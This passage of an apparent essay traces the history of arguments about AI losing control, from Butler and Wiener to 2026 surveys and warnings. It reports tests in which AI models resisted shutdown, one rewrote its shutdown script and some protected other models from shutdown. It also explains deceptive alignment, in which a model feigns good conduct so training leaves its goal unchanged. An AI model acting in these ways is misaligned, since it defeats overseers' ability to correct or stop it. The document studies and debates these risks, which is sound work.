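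Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when nobody had told them to allow it. When the user told them to allow it, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in 2 per cent of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

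Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a rival explanation. In this account the models had two conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and did not know which mattered more. The company's researchers ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter measure, counting only an immediate call for the next problem as compliance:

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compliance |
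|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow the shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace you | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. The model also complied every time the order to shut down came after it had finished its problems. With the clearest instructions, o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

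These results are good evidence against a desire to survive for its own sake, but Omohundro never claimed that machines would have one. His chess robot resists being switched off because it could no longer play chess, and Gemini's written reasoning showed it resisting so that it could finish its problems. Readers made this point in comments on the post. Someone replied, accepting that a model may reason that shutdown would stop its present task, but seeing no evidence of a general habit of self-preservation. The tests therefore support a modest form of instrumental convergence, in models that also give great weight to clear instructions. They are a poor guide to what a model would do if it believed the threat, because in a third of the runs where Gemini had no advance instructions and failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle.

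Newer models still interfere with shutdown in some tests. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, reports an assessment by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that DeepSeek paid for the work. In scripted exercises without added guardrails, the model rewrote the script in 40 per cent of the relevant cases. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to insert shutdown requests into recordings of existing tasks, including real work by software developers, so that researchers need not build a new exercise for each test.

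Instrumental convergence may not explain every case. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California tests in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers tentatively suggested that the models might be copying how people protect one another in the writing the models learned from.

### Goals that training produces

Wiener warned people to be sure of the purpose they put into a machine. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and four colleagues argued that a machine might end up with a different purpose even if people chose the right one. One of the five, Scott Garrabrant, worked at MIRI, and the group also posted the paper in parts on LessWrong, so this argument too came from within the movement.

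Developers train a modern AI system by repeatedly adjusting it to raise its score, rather than by writing a goal into it. If training produces a system that itself plans towards a goal, that goal only has to lead to high scores during training. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who want other things and use contraception.

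Suppose developers train a robot to reach the exit of a maze, and every exit in training has a green door. A robot whose goal is to reach the exit and one whose goal is to reach green doors will score equally well. The developers will learn which they have only when they test it in a maze with a green door somewhere else. If a robot with the green-door goal understood its situation, it might deliberately head for exits so that the developers wouldn't change that goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and it explains how ordinary training could lead to Bostrom's treacherous turn.

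Turing anticipated part of this argument in 1951. His machine with pleasure and pain keys could have learned to seek its teacher's smile instead of the right answer, but he did not draw that conclusion. Wiener warned about chess machines that learn when their designers have failed to make the rules unchangeable, whereas Hubinger and colleagues apply the worry to a score that is entirely correct.

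The argument shows that unintended goals are possible, but it is hard to say how likely they are. Thorstad examines a later attempt to do so by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training record. In a new situation, they can take any goal that favours shutdown and swap two of its rewards to get an equally likely goal that favours carrying on. The chance that the machine accepts shutdown then approaches zero as the number of ways of carrying on grows.

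Thorstad rejects the assumption because it would also imply that a machine that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be as likely as not to steal an albino one. He is right that models generalise better than that, so we can learn little about real systems from the result. But he concedes that they do not generalise perfectly, and he supports giving them plenty of experience with shutdown requests during training. That is a sensible response to the danger Hubinger and colleagues described, however likely it is.

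### The arguments compared

A dash means that the writer did not make the argument:

| Argument | Butler | Turing | Wiener | Good | Later writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines take control | Yes, gradually | Yes, no motive given | People may lose control | Yes | Yes |
| A wrong goal does harm without malice | – | – | Yes | Stresses aims, gives no case | Yes |
| Intelligence explosion | – | – | – | Yes | Taken from Good |
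| Goal independence | – | – | Assumed | Assumed | Bostrom |
| Complexity of human values | – | – | In part | – | Yudkowsky |
| Instrumental convergence | – | – | – | Behaviour, no reason | Omohundro |
| Feigned good conduct | – | – | – | In part | Bostrom |
| Designs that accept correction | – | Off switch only | Human override | Wants a "docile" machine | Soares and colleagues |
| Unintended goals from training | – | A hint | A hint | – | Hubinger and colleagues |
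| Harm through institutions and media | – | – | Yes | International rivalry | Mostly missing |

Wiener wrote at least as much about factories, newspapers and governments as about machines that escape control, while the six later arguments mostly concern a machine and the people who made it. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, credit Wiener with an early version of the alignment problem, but observe that most technical discussion of alignment is about one person and one agent. The shutdown example doesn't address who owns the button, or whether that person has accurate reports of what the machine is doing. Wiener's main fear about the governing machine was that a few people would use it to control everyone else, which would be easier if the machine accepted every correction from its owners.

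The later writers paid some attention to society. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition was an attempt to serve humanity as a whole. Critch and Krueger went further in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), questioning whether it was enough to study one person and one system. Critch came from the rationalist movement. *ARCHES* lists social conditions that could lead to extinction, including unsafe races between developers, machines displacing people from the economy, and people growing feeble through dependence on machines. It also lists damage to public discussion, but only discussion of existential safety. Wiener had worried more broadly about who owned the newspapers and radio stations, and whether a society that learned about itself through them could notice any of its mistakes.

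## How the history is used in today's dispute, 2014 to 2026

In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and Stuart Russell summed up the danger of advanced AI as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". As the concern spread beyond specialists, people began to argue about its origins. Some critics distrust it because they trace it to a subculture and its donors. Defenders trace it to Turing and Wiener, and think this makes it respectable. Other critics agree that the concern is old and find its age reassuring, because the disaster has never happened.

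### A subculture and its donors

Critics who blame a subculture can draw on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper by Gebru and Torres in the online journal *First Monday*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the wish to bring about Vinge's singularity), cosmism (the hope that people will merge with technology and spread through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority). Gebru and Torres argue that the moral framework behind much of the effort to build general AI is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition". They say people in this movement use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. They urge researchers to work instead on defined tasks for which people can develop safety protocols.

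*The TESCREAL Bundle* mainly criticizes the wish to build general AI, not the fear of it. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces the paper on a web page of the same name by asking how general AI came to be "a dominant goal in AI". Citing the paper to show that rationalists invented the fear goes beyond its main argument. Even its account of where the goal came from needs care, since Turing, Minsky, Newell and Simon were all trying to build intelligent machines decades before the Extropians' mailing list opened. One remark in the early literature does fit the paper's link between general AI and eugenics. Good expressed hope in specially bred human geniuses, but his case for the ultraintelligent machine did not depend on it.

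Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* objects that Torres's case for the danger of these movements rests mainly on their fondness for "wild thought experiments". Torres criticises Bostrom, for example, for arguing that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh the certain deaths of many people alive today. Bostrom's argument has no bearing on whether a machine would resist being switched off, though readers may find it repellent and it does matter to how a movement would use power.

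Ahmed and colleagues (2024) make a narrower and better supported claim in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the same issue of *First Monday*. They describe an "AI safety epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, that has formed since the early 2000s. They find that four practices hold it together: web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a university society, reads *Superintelligence*, and chooses a career on the advice of people she meets in the society. She goes to work on language models at a technology company and reads safety papers on the community's forums in her spare time. Eventually she notices that the community that shaped her decisions is also shaping what journalists and politicians think about AI.

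The philosopher Alice Crary (2026), in *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, complains that Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two founders of effective altruism, present longtermism without mentioning that the ideas behind it had circulated in Silicon Valley decades earlier. She traces those ideas through Bostrom, who joined the Extropians' list as a graduate student and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Her chronology is sound, but it concerns longtermism, and someone can fear losing control of machines within a decade without any theory about the far future.

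Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, goes further and calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism", arguing that its leaders deliberately replaced the transhumanists' optimism about technology with talk of safety and existential risk. Yudkowsky's history doesn't fit this account well, because he became alarmed about nine years before effective altruism took its name, though others may have found the language of safety useful later.

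The subtitle of the science writer Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026) calls the destruction of humanity by AI "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". Ball thinks technology companies have exploited a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines to make their products seem like the work of geniuses. He may be right about how some executives use the story today, but he is wrong about where it came from, because in 1960 the industry was denying the danger. Freethink reproduces clippings from that year, including the headline "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat", and Samuel was one of those experts.

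### What money and institutions changed

Much of what these critics say about the years after 2000 is right. In the 1970s Michie could not raise £4,000 for a two-year study of the dangers of machine intelligence. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Inflation explains very little of that difference. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried added a large amount through his FTX Future Fund, which dissolved the same year when his company went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues say his money helped bring the community's ideas into the mainstream.

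Donors have also influenced which questions researchers study. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter on these donors, describes their efforts as "unusually focused on technical, rather than social issues". The later writers' arguments show the same imbalance, with much more about off switches than about who owns them. The chapter also notes a tension in funding safety work at laboratories that are racing to build more capable AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* observes that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, which let them avoid some of academia's problems but perhaps lose some of its strengths.

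Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue of *First Monday*, argue that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" appears to constrain what computer scientists can publish (reported by Hendrix, 2024, in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). If they are right, industrial money could just as easily keep researchers quiet about a product's dangers as make them exaggerate those dangers.

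None of this settles whether the concern is justified. Even a critic who showed that one billionaire had paid every researcher in the field would still have to say which step of the argument fails. The result of the calculation about a machine with a shutdown button, for example, does not depend on who funded it.

An argument's origins do matter when people rely on testimony. If a hundred researchers learned an argument on the same forum and draw salaries from the same donor, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions. This affects estimates that nobody can yet check, such as the probability of extinction, and is a good reason to seek opinions from outside the community.

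### Turing and Wiener as authorities

Defenders of the concern, such as Russell and Bengio, can answer the charge that it came from an internet subculture by naming people who died before the internet existed. Burden and colleagues put Turing in the title of their history and write that the speculative arguments of the twentieth century "have had a profound influence on later thinkers". This influence is well documented for Good, whom Vinge and Yudkowsky cited. Nobody has found comparable evidence of influence for Wiener, whose argument about purposes is the closest to the modern one.

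Turing and Wiener found the idea plausible before LessWrong existed, which refutes one form of the criticism, namely that only people immersed in LessWrong could find it plausible. But their reputations cannot show that it is true. Burden and colleagues themselves quote Turing's admission in 1950 that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views on machine intelligence. In the same 1950 paper, Turing called the statistical evidence for telepathy "overwhelming". Wiener expected mass unemployment by about 1970, and Good guessed that the ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978. Their arguments deserve attention when they are good, and Wiener's bottle factory example would be just as instructive if it had come from an unknown engineer.

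An opinion is not mainstream just because two or three famous people held it. Samuel rejected Wiener's warning within months, and when researchers met at Serbelloni twelve years later, their reading list did not include Wiener. Historians still disagree about how seriously Turing meant his prediction.

Wiener is particularly easy for both sides to cite because he changed his emphasis. The columnist Michael Hiltzik (2026) replied to the alarm of 2026 with *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, and in the rest of the title he tells readers to worry about the humans behind the bots. Wiener made nearly the same point in 1950, in a passage that *The history of digital ethics* quotes, when he called governing machines "helpless by themselves" but dangerous in the hands of people who want control. A defender of the modern concern can cite what Wiener wrote in 1960 with equal justification.

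People also overstate what Wiener said. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes his sentence about the approaching "dominance of the machine" but omits the words that attribute the idea of this catastrophe to Butler. It then attributes to Wiener the view that capable machines may question human control, try to reverse it and dominate people. That fits his remarks about the clever slave, but not his main argument, in which the machine does harm by obeying.

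### An alarm that never came true

Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that collects old panics about new technology, draws the opposite lesson from Wiener's early warning. According to its article, which Freethink reprinted, Wiener opened his 1959 lecture by admitting that Butler's predictions had not come true, then explained why advances in machines had made the situation different. The article concludes that "Wiener's prophecies didn't come true, like Samuel Butler's before him", and adds, with obvious irony, that this time, like last time, it is different.

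The argument is effective against forecasts with dates, such as Wiener's of mass unemployment. Grba (2025) observes in *Insidious Imaginaries* that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field began, partly because its central concepts are so vague. Readers therefore have good reason to doubt anyone who predicts a breakthrough or a disaster by a particular year.

Wiener's warning about control, by contrast, was conditional. The sentence that Pessimists Archive quotes begins, "If the machines become more and more efficient", so years in which machines stay weak cannot refute it. As an invented example, suppose a reader in 1960 gave Wiener a 50 per cent chance of being right about learning machines that act too fast for anyone to correct. Sixty years without such machines would look the same whether he was right or wrong, so the reader should still put the chance at 50 per cent.

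Now suppose that people build these machines, and that if Wiener was right they bring a one in ten chance of disaster every year. If he was right, the chance of ten quiet years in a row is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35. If he was wrong, ten quiet years are certain. After ten quiet years, the chance that he was right has therefore fallen to

0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 1), or about 26 per cent.

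Years without disaster are strong evidence against a warning only once the machines it describes are in use. Real computers have partly met Wiener's conditions, so their good record since 1960 is some evidence against his warning, but much weaker evidence than sixty years of safe superintelligence would be.

Anyone who reviews past predictions of human extinction will find that they all failed, because a correct one would have left nobody to review it. People can learn more from the record of warnings about smaller disasters, because those leave survivors.

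Pessimists Archive could still answer that a warning which always applies to the next generation of machines can never be wrong, and so tells people nothing. It is fair to ask for predictions that someone can check along the way, and they are easier to provide now than in 1960, because the condition the warning depends on is no longer remote. Chan, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, write that human-level AI has gone in a decade from "far-fetched speculation" to "a concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organisations. Wiener's more modest prediction, that learning machines would find ways to score well while defeating the purpose of the game, has come true many times in tests of AI agents.

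### What AI researchers think

A survey might settle who is in the mainstream if forerunners and funders cannot. The most thorough is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which appeared in a journal in October 2025. The researchers collected the answers in October 2023, when they wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues. That was about 20,000 people, of whom 2,778 replied. AI Impacts, the Berkeley group that ran the survey, gives the response rate as 15 per cent in its *FAQ*. It ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results when it wrote the FAQ.

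Everyone answered a question about how good or bad the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence" would be, and almost everyone also received one of three questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

| What the respondents estimated | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 38% |
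| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The third row should be no higher than the second, because failing to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, and their answers cluster on round numbers, so a difference of four percentage points in the last column was enough to move the median from 5 to 10. The answers are rough guesses, and Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research but not in forecasting.

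Opinions also vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2 per cent for the question in the second row, more than three times the median, so a minority must have given very high figures. Although 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of that group still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more. The share giving at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48 per cent in 2022 to 38 per cent in 2023, so concern has not risen steadily.

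The survey included parts of the historical argument. Respondents read Russell's account of machines that give people what they ask for, which Wiener had put in nearly the same words in 1964. Fifty-four per cent called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. The median respondent gave Good's argument for an intelligence explosion an even chance of being broadly correct, but the median estimate of the chance that AI would become vastly better than people at every profession within two years of reaching human level was only 10 per cent. Of eleven traits that AI systems might have by 2043, researchers thought the least likely was taking actions to gain power, which Omohundro and Bostrom put at the centre of their case.

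Researchers worried more about the dangers that Wiener had discussed before 1954. Seventy-nine per cent said that manipulation of public opinion deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73 per cent said the same about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

AI Impacts has connections with the AI safety community, so its survey cannot be a wholly independent check on that community's views. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined an invitation to take part because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts replies in its FAQ that the invitation did not mention risk, that about 95 per cent of the people who answered one question reached the end, and that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject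 also gave a median of 5 per cent. The last point is persuasive because it shows that committed worriers did not produce the result, but it also means that much of the result comes from people who had hardly thought about the question.

The audience at a Harvard event on existential risk answered a similar question before the speakers began. Their median answer fell between 40 and 60 per cent, about ten times the researchers' figure. People who choose to attend such an event are evidently very different from the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which people with outstanding records in forecasting contests gave a much lower chance of AI causing extinction by 2100, 0.38 per cent.

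A University College London survey, which seems at first to contradict all this, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3.4 per cent named existential risk, 4.0 per cent alignment and control, 2.0 per cent advanced AI and 1.0 per cent human disempowerment. Together these make up only about a tenth of the answers. Malicious use led with 10.6 per cent. AI Impacts gives a response rate of 4 per cent for what appears to be the same survey, so the results are a weaker guide to the whole field.

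The two results are compatible. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. Karanam's headline suggests that researchers are not concerned, but an answer about their single greatest worry cannot show that. Claims that the whole field fears extinction are also overstated. More than half of the respondents to the AI Impacts survey thought that people's concerns about AI were due at least "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of the research.

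About half of those who answered Michie's 1972 poll thought the risk of a takeover was more than negligible, and in 2023 about half put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. These results cannot show whether concern rose or fell over fifty years, because Michie's sample was far smaller and he asked about takeover, not extinction, and in words instead of numbers. They do suggest that many specialists took the possibility seriously both in 2023 and in 1972, before Yudkowsky was born.

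### The statements of 2026

In 2023, well-known researchers signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority". The warnings became more urgent in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. Ball recounts that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable" on the BBC. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

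A few days later Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. In *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, written for the Associated Press, Veiga (2026) described this as the revival of "a long-running debate". Amodei's warning has a time frame, unlike Wiener's warning about control, so people will be able to judge it fairly soon, although they may disagree about whether the companies did enough to prevent such a takeover.

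Hinton and Bengio argued from the machines of the day, without needing to draw on Turing. In *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really destroy humanity?"), Dong (董) reports Hinton's remark that the risk is hard to estimate because people have never made anything that might be cleverer than they are. Bengio wrote that companies' attempts to correct their models might only hide the problem, by rewarding models that cheat without getting caught. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, disagreed with part of the diagnosis and blamed the summer's attacks by AI agents on weak security around the test environments, not on an inner drive towards autonomy. Samuel made much the same reply to Wiener in 1960. Both replies have the same limitation, because a machine can do harm without such a drive.

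On 28 September 2026 more than 20 researchers published a paper on an "intelligence explosion", Good's term from 1965. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) lists Hinton and Bengio among them, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Dawn Song of Berkeley. Unlike Good, the researchers had measurements. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. The researchers named human extinction as an extreme result of losing control. They also warned of a danger Wiener would have recognised, that AI could weaken the checks on power.

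Ball complains that journalists barely questioned these people because they assumed that whoever builds a technology must know best. He has a point, because building AI does not make someone good at predicting its effects, and several of the signatories work for companies that profit from AI's reputation for power. But his own explanation cannot account for all of them. Hubinger's work grew out of the rationalist movement, and Clark and Pachocki help to run AI companies. Bengio and Hinton made their names in university research on neural networks, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Their agreement shows that the arguments persuade people with different careers and social circles, though they may well have learned some of those arguments from rationalists, so it does not prove that they reached them independently.

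The concern has also gained support outside computing. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, has the support of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies. Organisations that campaign on AI risk, such as the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI, also endorsed it, so it is not evidence of a separate movement. The AFL-CIO's technology institute supports it too. Wiener had taken his warnings to the CIO in the 1940s, before it became part of the AFL-CIO.
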